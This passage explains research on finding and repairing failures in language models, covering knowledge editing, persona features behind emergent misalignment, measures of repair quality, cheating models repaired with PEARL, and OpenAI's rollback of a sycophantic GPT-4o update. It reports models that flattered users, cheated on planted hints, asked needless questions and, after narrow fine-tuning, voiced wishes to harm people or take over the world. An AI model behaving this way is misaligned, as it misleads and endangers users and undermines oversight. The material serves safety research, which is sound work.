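Methods can also agree on where a fact is located without showing where to edit it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in hidden words instead of writing strictly from left to right. Three ways of locating facts agreed closely in both models. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing kept working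 well in layers where tracing found little. These figures compare averages for whole layers, whereas Hase and colleagues compared individual facts, so the high correlation in LLaDA does not contradict their result.

### Locating the right stage of a calculation

Some findings about models' internals have led to better repairs. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the outcome depends on the kind of component researchers locate. They edited three models with 7 to 9 billion weights to make the models name the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. Earlier work had shown that a model answers such questions in two stages. In the lookup stage, certain feed-forward modules add the sport to the activations for the athlete's name. In the extraction stage, later components read out the sport and put it into the form the question requires.

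Causal tracing measures only the effect on the final answer, and Guo and colleagues found that edits guided by it changed the extraction components more than the lookup modules. Those edits often failed when the question was asked in another form. On multiple-choice questions, edits to the lookup modules produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than edits located in other ways.

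The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63 per cent of the supposedly forgotten answers after edits guided by tracing, but only about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup. After the edits guided by tracing, a simple classifier could still identify the true sport from the early layers almost perfectly, so the knowledge had remained in the model.

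In the three-weight model, the ordinary question corresponds to *y* and the multiple-choice question to *z*. A corrected fact should change both, so it is better to edit *w1*, which comes before the paths divide. Guo and colleagues could choose this edit because they knew what each stage did and which answers should change together. However, finding the lookup modules took manual analysis, and for some tasks, such as changing the sport of every basketball player, most ways of choosing the layers worked about equally well.

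### The persona features in GPT‑4o

Emergent misalignment is a much broader failure than a wrong fact. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads to malicious answers on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for its source inside GPT‑4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler patterns called features, in this case 2.1 million of them.

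The researchers compared the features before and after the harmful training and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They steered the model with each one. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on speech by morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the activations of the original GPT‑4o produced misaligned answers. Subtracting it from the activations of the misaligned models suppressed such answers, at a strength that kept incoherent output to 10 per cent or less.

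The feature was also useful as an early warning. Its activity rose when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, while the ordinary test for misalignment still gave a score of zero. A developer who monitored the feature could stop and check the data before the behaviour became visible.

Wang and colleagues also found a repair that lasts without steering. They took the GPT‑4o model that 6,000 examples of insecure code had made misaligned and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5 per cent, although that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Some other kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original levels after longer retraining.

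The researchers chose those examples without using the toxic persona feature. They took secure code because insecure code had caused the problem, and health advice because it was unrelated. The repair is good evidence that this particular failure is easy to reverse, but not that locating the feature showed where to change the weights. Wang and colleagues also say their task was relatively straightforward. They already knew the misbehaviour, could reproduce it easily, and could compare the model just before and after a short period of training.

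A later paper, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), used internal directions of this kind more directly. It removed a whole group of persona directions, and the misalignment did not re-emerge during a second pass through the training data. Two earlier attempts by other groups had only penalised such directions during training, and training got around the penalty.

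### From steering to a change in the weights

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) followed one failure from location to repair in *Human Interventions as Labels*. Their models, acting as office assistants, asked for clarification they did not need. When told to send the only draft addressed to Sam, for example, the assistant would ask which one. Four of the five models asked needless questions on 84 to 90 per cent of clear requests, and the fifth, Phi‑4, did so on 36 per cent.

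The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to find a direction that separated cases where the model was about to ask a question from cases where it was about to act. Shifting the activations along this direction at one layer turned 72 to 100 per cent of needless questions into actions, depending on the model. Random directions changed almost nothing, but the researchers tested them only at a milder strength. At that strength, the direction the probes found worked in only 12 to 20 per cent of cases in four of the models.

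In four of the models, the probes also showed that the activations correctly marked a clear request as clear even when the model asked for clarification. Changing that mark had almost no effect in the two models where the researchers tried it. Training those four models to recognise ambiguity would therefore not repair the behaviour. Only in Phi‑4 did the needless questions go with internal uncertainty.

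To repair the model at runtime, software shifted the activations only when one probe indicated that the request was clear and the other indicated that the model was about to ask a question. On three sets of 200 new tasks, this cut the failures of Qwen2.5‑3B from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. Justified questions fell by only two to four out of about 93. A system prompt against unnecessary questions made the problem worse.

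Steering worked here because the repair was the same operation as the test that located the behaviour, and because the two probes kept steering from being applied to most other requests. But the located direction wasn't always the best one to steer along. In a second model, gemma‑2‑2b, a direction derived from instructions to always ask or never ask reduced the burden on the supervisor by 89 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for the located direction.

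Changing a model's weights affects every request that passes through them. Zavattari and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the supervisor's corrections in two ways, changing either only the located layers or all layers. On Qwen, the version confined to the located layers passed every criterion in all three runs, while the version that changed all layers lost too many justified questions each time. On three other models, the confined version failed and the other usually passed. On Phi‑4, the confined version passed in some runs and failed in others.

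The researchers tried to predict which models would benefit from the confined version. Before testing further models, they wrote down a rule based on how much the located direction overlapped with the direction for always or never asking. That rule failed, and so did a revised one based on the depth of the located layer. They then stopped, as planned. They had located the failure in all five models, but they could find out which way of changing the weights was better only by training both versions and testing what else had changed.

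## What makes a repair safe, and how that is measured

Zavattari and colleagues rejected some versions of their office assistants because those versions had stopped asking justified questions as well as needless ones. The researchers noticed only because they had measured both kinds of question. A safe repair removes the target failure, keeps it from returning and does no unacceptable damage to other behaviours. Checking all of this takes four measures.

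### Four measures

Removal is the share of the original failure rate that a repair takes away. With *R* as the rate of the failure on the prompts where people found it,

*removal = (R before − R after) / R before*

If a chatbot invents a source in 40 per cent of its answers before the repair and in 4 per cent afterwards, removal is 36/40, or 90 per cent.

Generalisation is the same calculation on variants that nobody used in making the repair, such as the same request in other words, on another subject or late in a long conversation. With *R′* as the failure rate on those variants,

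*generalisation = (R′ before − R′ after) / R′ before*

If a repair lowers the rate of invented sources on new subjects only from 40 to 30 per cent, its generalisation is 25 per cent, and it works mainly on prompts like those in the repair data.

Preservation concerns tasks that the repair was not meant to change. It compares the two versions of the model case by case:

*preservation = cases right before and after / cases right before*

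If a model answered 900 questions correctly before a repair and still answers 860 of them correctly afterward, its preservation is 860/900, or 95.6 per cent.

Durability is the share of the removal that survives later training:

*durability = (R before − R later) / (R before − R after)*

Suppose the developer trains the repaired chatbot to write better code, and invented sources rise from 4 to 13 per cent. Durability is then (40 − 13)/(40 − 4), or 75 per cent.

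A repair can do very well on one measure and badly on another. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, used ROME to make ten edits in a row to Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. One edit gave Tirana as the city where Abel Seyler lived when he died. Average accuracy rose from 35.8 to 98.3 per cent on the exact questions, and by the same amount on reworded questions. If every wrong answer counts as a failure, removal and generalisation to new wordings were both about 97 per cent.

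Accuracy on questions that follow from the new fact rose only from 57.1 to 59.2 per cent, a generalisation of about 5 per cent. For example, a model that places Seyler's death in Tirana should also place it in Albania, but the edits seldom carried over to such questions. Answers about similar but unrelated subjects stayed stable in about 80 per cent of cases.

None of the measures has a natural pass mark, so someone has to decide how much of each is enough, depending on the harm at stake. Removing 90 per cent of a verbal tic is plenty, but a chatbot that still recommends one in ten of the dangerous doses it used to recommend needs more work.

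### What an average hides

Developers often summarise preservation as a change in an overall score. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly before a repair and 920 afterwards. The score has gone from 90 to 92 per cent, which looks like pure gain, but the individual answers could have changed like this:

| | Right after the repair | Wrong after the repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
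| Right before | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Wrong before | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The repair fixed 60 answers and broke 40. The score would also be 92 per cent if it had fixed 20 and broken none, or fixed all 100 and broken 80, because the score reflects only the difference between the two numbers.

A repair's safety also depends on which answers it breaks. If 50 of the questions concern drug doses, the old model might have answered 45 of them correctly. If all 40 regressions are in that group, accuracy on doses drops from 90 to 10 per cent, and a pharmacist would not accept the repair even though the overall score improves.

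Some of the 40 may be chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two attempts. A tester can estimate how many by running the old version twice. If 15 of its right answers come out wrong the second time, roughly 15 of the 40 apparent regressions would probably have appeared without any repair. This check requires the old version and the result for each question, so nobody can do it from published totals.

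### Behaviours that nobody tested

Preservation covers only the tasks that someone thought to test. Suppose 50 behaviours went untested, and a repair has a 2 per cent chance of spoiling each one, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 survive is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, so

*P(at least one regression) = 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.364 ≈ 0.64*

If a repair has an independent 2 per cent chance of damaging each of a model's many behaviours, it is more likely than not to damage at least one of them. The 2 per cent is an assumption, and nobody knows the true figure for a commercial model.

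Independence between the behaviours is also an assumption, and the side effects of steering that Ong and colleagues measured show that it is unrealistic. The table keeps the 2 per cent but links the behaviours in different ways.

| How the 50 behaviours are linked | Chance of at least one regression | Average number of regressions when there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 64% | 1.6 |
| Ten groups of five, each group regressing together | 18% | 5.5 |
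| All 50 regress together | 2% | 50 |

In every row, the expected number of regressions is one, because 50 times 0.02 is one. When behaviours tend to regress together, a repair is less likely to cause any regression, but one that does causes many more. Behaviours can also be linked so that a regression in one makes a regression in another less likely. For example, a change that makes a model more cautious may reduce its helpfulness, while a change that makes it less cautious may reduce its safety. In the extreme case where no two of the 50 can regress together, the chance that one of them does is 100 per cent.

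If behaviours were strongly linked, testers could catch every regression by testing one behaviour from each linked group, but they would have to know the groups beforehand.

### Searching for side effects automatically

One way round this problem is to compare the two versions without a list of behaviours. The procedure that Pope and colleagues published in May 2026 does so in four steps:

1. Both versions answer the same prompts in free text of up to 112 tokens. The prompts come from three public collections: statements about personality and values in 135 categories, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and about 23,700 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia. Software groups the questions and the sentences by subject.
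2. For each group, a strong language model (GPT‑5 in this study) reads 20 answers from each version and writes a short hypothesis about how they differ.
3. A cheaper model reads the hypothesis and one new answer. The researchers hide which version wrote the answer, and the cheaper model scores from 0 to 100 how well it fits the description of the original. This happens 120 to 400 times per hypothesis in the tests on real changes.
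4. The researchers keep a hypothesis only if the scores separate the two versions better than chance would.

They measure the separation by the probability that a random answer from the original version scores higher than a random answer from the changed one. A value of 0.5 means the hypothesis can't tell the versions apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. With 135 hypotheses and the usual 5 per cent threshold, about seven useless ones would pass by chance, so they tighten the threshold to keep false alarms to no more than 5 per cent of the accepted hypotheses on average.

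Pope and colleagues first checked the procedure on differences they had created. They instructed a model to answer as one of 36 characters, such as a narcissist or a Buddhist, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. In every run, at least one accepted hypothesis described the character, even though the prompts in that group were about something else. On average, this happened in 65 per cent of the prompt groups. For a character opposed to LGBTQ rights, it happened in only 10 per cent, probably because the model tended to avoid playing it.

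They then compared three changed models with their originals. The first had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek‑R1, a model trained to reason step by step. The second was the model with the ten ROME edits. The third was a model from which other researchers had tried to erase knowledge of Harry Potter. The table gives the average number of accepted hypotheses over three runs.

| Change to the model | Personality and values (of 135) | Unfinished sentences (of 50) | Misconceptions (of 15) |
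|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten ROME edits | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Erasing Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The ROME results are the most surprising, because ten small factual corrections should hardly affect a model's values. On the usual yes-or-no version of the personality test, the edits moved the probability of agreeing by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. In free text, however, the edited model often turned ordinary prompts into psychological questionnaires. It drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, and described film actors as exiles or victims of assassination. It also justified harm and deception more often. Two of the ten edits gave Tirana and Tajikistan as places where people died, which fits the drift. Pope and colleagues suspect that the questionnaires come from the question format of the edits, but did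 not test this.

The model without Harry Potter more often left sentences unfinished or filled them with vague or false details, even on subjects unrelated to the books. The difference was small, with separation values of at most 0.644. Prompts about personality and values showed no reliable difference, so a tester who used only those would have missed it.

A difference between the two versions isn't necessarily a regression. The model trained on reasoning stayed on topic better and rejected deception more consistently than its original, which most people would call an improvement. Each hypothesis also describes several differences, and some of them may be false even if the hypothesis passes the test. The number of accepted hypotheses also depends on which model does the scoring. With a different scorer, the average for the ROME edits fell from 29 to 14. Because the procedure samples typical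 answers to single prompts, it can miss rare failures and those that need a long conversation. However, the outside models it uses cost only about nine cents per hypothesis, and anyone who can send prompts to both versions can run it.

### Whether a repair survives further training

Most models go through more training after a repair, either because the developer updates them or because other people fine-tune the published weights. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested how well repairs hold up. They built two kinds of faulty model on purpose:

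- The narrow-trigger model cheated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a hint at a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior researcher had chosen option E. Without a hint it answered normally.
- The broad-trigger model had gone through fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code. It showed emergent misalignment, with harmful answers to 29.5 per cent of open questions that had nothing to do with code.

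The researchers repaired the cheating model in several ways. They fine-tuned it with supervised learning on 1,000 questions with hints, each paired with honest reasoning and the right answer. In reinforcement learning, they rewarded the right answer and penalised the planted one. They also used gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the bad examples to make the model less likely to produce them.

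They also designed Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL). Earlier work had shown that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, so a model that gets past those words may carry on misbehaving. PEARL therefore collects bad answers from the faulty model and cuts them off at random points. The model has to continue from there, and the reward depends only on the continuation. This trains the model to recover from a bad start as well as to avoid one.

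The researchers measured cheating as the share of questions that the model got right without the hint but changed to the planted wrong answer with it. For GPT‑OSS‑20B, an open model from OpenAI, the rate rose from 26.1 per cent to 70.3 per cent after the researchers taught it to cheat. The table gives the rate after three repairs, and again after two kinds of further training. The last column gives the result of the durability formula for the training on cheating.

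| Repair | Straight after | After 6,000 mathematics and coding examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% | 53% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% | 71% |

All three methods looked successful right after the repair, but training on cheating then undid a large part of each repair. That is a harsh test, closer to sabotage than to an ordinary update. Training on the mathematics and coding examples is more like what a developer would do, and after it the rate nearly doubled for the two standard methods, although nothing in the new data encouraged cheating.

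The methods differed more clearly on the broad-trigger model. Supervised fine-tuning on general safety examples cut its harmful answers to 3.8 per cent, and PEARL, after a short round of supervised fine-tuning, cut them to 1.0 per cent. After training on another 18,000 examples of insecure code, the rates rose to 14.8 and 1.7 per cent. With fine-tuning on secure code, a repair that Wang and colleagues had proposed, the rate rose from 4.6 to 16.8 per cent. On 48 questions that the researchers had not used for training or for their main test, the rate rose from 1.6 to 2.0 per cent with PEARL and from 4.7 to 10.4 per cent with supervised fine-tuning, so PEARL's advantage did not depend on the eight main questions. Ordinary training on mathematics and code did not bring the harmful answers back under any of the methods the researchers tested this way.

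On the smaller Qwen3‑4B, however, where a hint triggered the fault, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL against 2,000 cheating examples. Its training data addressed the fault directly, which is only possible when the repairer knows the trigger.

Results from the same small model show why researchers should not report removal alone. Gradient ascent cut its cheating from 71.9 to 0.6 per cent, a removal of 99 per cent. But its accuracy on questions with hints was then 0.7 per cent, so it had stopped cheating without starting to answer correctly. Plain reinforcement learning left cheating at 74.8 per cent and cut accuracy on ordinary questions from 46.8 to 25.1 per cent. Training on mathematics and code after that reinforcement learning brought cheating down to 5.2 per cent, so further training can repair a failure by accident as well as bring one back.

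He and colleagues tested preservation only with multiple-choice questions. PEARL did well on these, but a model can keep its test scores and still become ruder, vaguer or more evasive. The two faults were also easy to trigger and score. Flattery, which caused the best-known failure in a released model, is less clear-cut than a planted hint or advice to take expired medicine.

### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

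Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes AI sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through answers that are "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI released an update of GPT‑4o with this fault over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version praised users when praise made no sense. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that it reassured people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. OpenAI said that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. An expert warned in Fortune (2025) that such a model can strengthen false beliefs about health or money. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

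OpenAI had combined several changes in the update, meant among other things to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

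Changes that are harmless on their own can cause harm together. Suppose flattery becomes noticeable when the pull towards agreement exceeds 10, and each of three changes adds 4. One change gives 4 and two give 8, so tests of single changes or pairs find nothing, but all three give 12, which makes the flattery noticeable.

OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Results were generally good on its automated tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, among other things. Its safety tests were mostly about harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for a launch tracked sycophancy, although people at the company had discussed the risk in GPT‑4o for some time. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But this was not an independent check, because the A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings as the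 new reward signal, so a model that had learned to please would score well on both.

The only warning came from experienced staff, who talk to each new model before launch in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they worried more about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because the metrics were good. The staff's impressions were a better guide than the metrics in this case, and OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision. In a blog post, the developer Simon Willison (2025) took the vibe checks as more evidence that the whole industry runs on "vibes".

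OpenAI watched early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

The company then announced changes to its process:

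- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and problems of personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results were good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the checks before release, and improve its automated and A/B tests more generally.
- Some updates would go first to users who had volunteered to try them and give feedback.
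- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance, because it expected little change.

In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction and to let users choose between several default personalities.

### What the tests could not replace

Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argues in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company had not run the right tests. That is true, but to choose those tests, someone had to expect that rewarding thumbs-up ratings would make the model flatter people, and then insist on measuring flattery before the launch. OpenAI's staff had most of the information they needed but did not connect it. Adding the missing test afterwards was easy, and it protects against the same failure but does little to catch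 the next unexpected one. Seven months later, complaints from users again led OpenAI to start an investigation, this time of the goblins.

A comparison like the one Pope and colleagues automated might have helped, since it does not require anyone to name flattery first, and it finds broad changes such as a general drift towards praise most easily. But someone would still have had to decide that the drift mattered more than the users' approval. OpenAI had rough evidence of the drift from its testers and gave more weight to the users' approval.

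Rollback was the safer remedy because OpenAI didn't need to be sure of the cause or predict how a new model would behave. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its fuller account on 2 May, it blamed the combination of changes, but still called this an "early assessment". If the company had waited for a sure explanation, users would have kept the flattering version for longer. If it had trained a corrected model based on an uncertain explanation, they would have received another untried version. Hundreds of millions of people had already used the previous version, so OpenAI had far better evidence of its behaviour than any test could provide for a new model. Changing the system prompt was faster and gave OpenAI more time, but like the later instruction against goblins, it could only suppress the habit.

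On the four measures, rollback returns the failure to its old rate, both on prompts that testers know and on those they don't, and restores everything the old version did well. It cannot improve on the old version, and GPT‑4o had already raised concerns about sycophancy before the April update. Rollback also doesn't make the next update safe. OpenAI still had to find a way to use the memory improvements and fresher data without the flattery, which required knowing what each change would do in combination with the others.

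## Why training one behaviour changes others

When OpenAI rewarded GPT‑4o for thumbs-up ratings, the training changed the same weights the model used for mathematics, code and medical questions. A short calculation shows when training one behaviour changes another and in which direction.

### One training step and its effect on another behaviour

During training, a number called the loss measures how badly the model does on the examples. Suppose a developer trains behaviour A while nobody trains behaviour B, and each behaviour has its own loss. The gradient of a loss is a list with one entry per weight, which gives how fast the loss rises when that weight increases. To lower the loss of A, a training step moves the weights a little in the direction opposite to A's gradient, *gA*:

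*θ′ = θ − η · gA*

Here *θ* stands for all the weights and *η* for the size of the step. To estimate the effect on B, multiply each entry of B's gradient, *gB*, by the change in the corresponding weight and add up the results. This sum is called a dot product:

*change in loss B ≈ gB · (θ′ − θ) = −η · (gA · gB)*

If a model has two weights, the loss for behaviour A has gradient (3, 4), and the step size is 0.01, then one gradient descent step on A lowers that loss by about 0.01 × (9 + 16) = 0.25. The step's effect on behaviour B depends on the gradient of B's loss.

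| Gradient of B | Dot product | Change in loss B | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 6 + 4 = 10 | −0.10 | B improves too |
| (4, −3) | 12 − 12 = 0 | 0 | None |
| (−2, −1) | −6 − 4 = −10 | +0.10 | B gets worse |

If A and B depended on entirely different weights, every product in the sum would be zero. Shared weights make a side effect possible but not certain, because the products can cancel, as they do for the gradient (4, −3).

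Opposed gradients explain catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. When the developer trains only on A, no gradient from B counteracts the rise in B's loss. If the developer mixes in examples of B, each step follows both gradients, and the loss of B changes by −η · (*gA · gB* + *gB · gB*). When *gB* is (−2, −1), that is −0.01 × (−10 + 5) = +0.05, half the increase from training on A alone. B's gradient also tends to grow as B gets worse, so the examples of B counteract the damage more strongly. Mixing in examples works only if the developer knows that B is at risk and has examples of it.

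### Where the rule fails

The rule describes one small step, but fine-tuning takes many, and both gradients change as the weights move. Training that does not harm a behaviour at first can therefore damage it later.

Fine-tuning a large model on harmless material, such as mathematics problems, can weaken its refusals of harmful requests. This is unexpected because safety behaviour seems to depend on a small number of directions in which the weights can move, and a random change to 7 billion weights would put only about one seven-millionth of its squared length into any given 1,000 directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, attribute the weakening to curvature, meaning that the gradient of the new task turns towards the directions that safety depends on as training proceeds.

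A model with two weights, *u* and *s*, shows how. Both start at 0, and the losses are

*loss A = −u − u·s, loss B = 100·s²*

B is at its best when *s* is 0, so its gradient there is zero and the rule predicts no side effect. The first step on A changes only *u*. Once *u* has grown, however, increasing *s* also lowers the loss of A, so later steps change *s* as well. With a step size of 0.1, training on A alone gives:

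| Training steps | *u* | *s* | Loss B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

With many tiny steps instead of four large ones, loss B would at first grow with the fourth power of the training time, so doubling that time would cause about 16 times the damage. Springer and colleagues prove a result of this form for language models. Their proof makes the idealised assumption that the model starts out performing each safety task perfectly, though they say weaker conditions are enough. A developer who compared the gradients only before training would be falsely reassured.

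### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can make a model forget skills, and it can also bring out behaviour that the model did not show before. Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case, emergent misalignment, in 2025. After they fine-tuned GPT‑4o and other models on Python code with security vulnerabilities, some answers to unrelated questions expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world.

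*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the data presented as educational. Neither dataset caused the effect, so neither fine-tuning on code nor the vulnerabilities themselves are enough to produce it. The effect also depends on the context in which the assistant wrote the insecure code.

How often it happens depends on the model, the data and the definition of a malicious answer. The effect was strongest in GPT‑4o and in Qwen2.5‑Coder‑32B, an open model for programming. The rate was 29.5 per cent in the model that He and colleagues set out to repair.

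Wang and colleagues showed that the effect is not limited to code. For eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions and fine-tuned GPT‑4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while the correct ones did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, so skimming the data for absurd advice would miss the more harmful kind. After training on bad car advice, the model's suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

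Reinforcement learning had the same effect. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3‑mini, a model that reasons step by step before answering, for inaccurate responses, it also became broadly misaligned. A reward is only a number and carries much less information than a written example. The researchers take this as a sign that training draws on something already present in the model. (Rewarding models on tasks where they can cheat causes related problems.)

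The results are less clear for ordinary human writing. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on such data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The answers with the most downvotes caused more misalignment, but those with the most upvotes caused some too, so good training data does not always prevent it.

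### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of people, fictional characters and AI systems, because it has to predict what they would write. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this view, training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. To predict the example's effect, a developer should therefore ask what sort of character that is.

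On this view, training resembles updating a probability on evidence. Suppose the model initially gives a 99 per cent probability that the Assistant is conscientious and would slip insecure code into 1 per cent of its answers, and a 1 per cent probability that it is malicious and would do so in 90 per cent. Training on one example of insecure code multiplies the odds of a malicious Assistant by 90, which raises its probability from 1 to about 48 per cent. A second example raises it to about 99 per cent. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would comply about equally often, so the odds would hardly change.

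This account fits the finding that training on the same insecure code no longer causes broad misalignment when researchers change the prompts so that the user explicitly requests it. This technique is called inoculation prompting. The account also fits a stranger result, in which a model trained to use archaic bird names then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century.

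Internal evidence supports the same explanation. The "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT‑4o was already active on pretraining text that quoted morally dubious characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for similar features in four models with public weights. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering a single feature made healthy models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

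Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They think the evidence does not quite support a strict version, in which fine-tuning only updates probabilities over characters. They also note that the internal patterns carried over from pretraining may be the easiest to interpret, which would make the evidence look more favourable than it is. *Story Imprinting* (2026) complicates the account by showing in experiments that assistants absorb traits from third-person stories about human characters who resemble them, although such stories give no direct evidence about the Assistant's own character.

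### Other explanations of emergent misalignment

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the persona account may be more of a high-level description than a mechanism. They also discuss catastrophic forgetting as a possible cause, in which fine-tuning may overwrite the safety behaviour learned in post-training and the model may then partly fall back on patterns from pretraining.

To test whether fine-tuning had simply undone post-training, researchers compared seven misaligned models with the pretrained model, question by question, on 320 questions about harmful matters. If it had, the scores should have matched, but all seven models scored significantly differently from the pretrained one. Scores on individual questions were still somewhat correlated, at about 0.30 on average, so forgetting post-training may be part of the cause.

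Wang and colleagues also found evidence that forgetting is not the whole explanation. They repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT‑4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so it had little safety training to forget. It scored only 7 per cent on their misalignment measure before the fine-tuning. Training it on wrong answers still made it about as misaligned as the same training made the ordinary version.

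Another explanation is that general misalignment is easier to learn than misalignment confined to one subject. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, Soligo and colleagues found that general misalignment was a more efficient and stable solution for the training algorithm. Zhang and colleagues looked for exceptions by training a Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They found no version that learned the advice equally well and stayed much better aligned elsewhere.

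Other researchers have proposed that fine-tuning pushes the model along a harmful direction that many kinds of bad data share, or that it releases harmful capabilities compressed in the weights. These ideas can all be partly true. For example, a villain character learned in pretraining could be the general solution that fine-tuning finds most easily, and the shared direction could be how the model represents that character.

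The choice of repair depends on which explanation is right. If the cause is forgetting, the developer should bring back the old safety examples. If it is persona selection, changing what the new examples imply about the Assistant should work better, and even unrelated good examples should help. Wang and colleagues' repair with a small amount of correct health advice fits persona selection. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly fast recovery that depended largely on the length of the training answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. They also found the original effect very sensitive to minor properties of the data. Anyone who claims a fast repair should therefore check that a trivial property such as answer length did not cause it.

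### Warmer answers, more mistakes

Harmless training data can have harmful side effects. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots and had each chatbot reply rewritten in a warmer tone, keeping the content the same as far as possible. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, from an 8-billion-weight Llama to GPT‑4o. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies, a small dataset for post-training.

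The researchers tested the models on questions with verifiable answers about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of these wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The gap between warm and original models was 11 points when the user also stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

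Standard tests gave little sign of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on broad knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest Llama on one test, and they refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who used only these tests to check that other behaviour was preserved would have passed most of the warm models.

To check whether warmth caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models made anywhere from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. Warm answers were also shorter, but the increase in errors was still 6.99 points after the researchers controlled for length. Asking for warmth in the system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. The cold and warm replies may have differed in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't isolate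 warmth perfectly.

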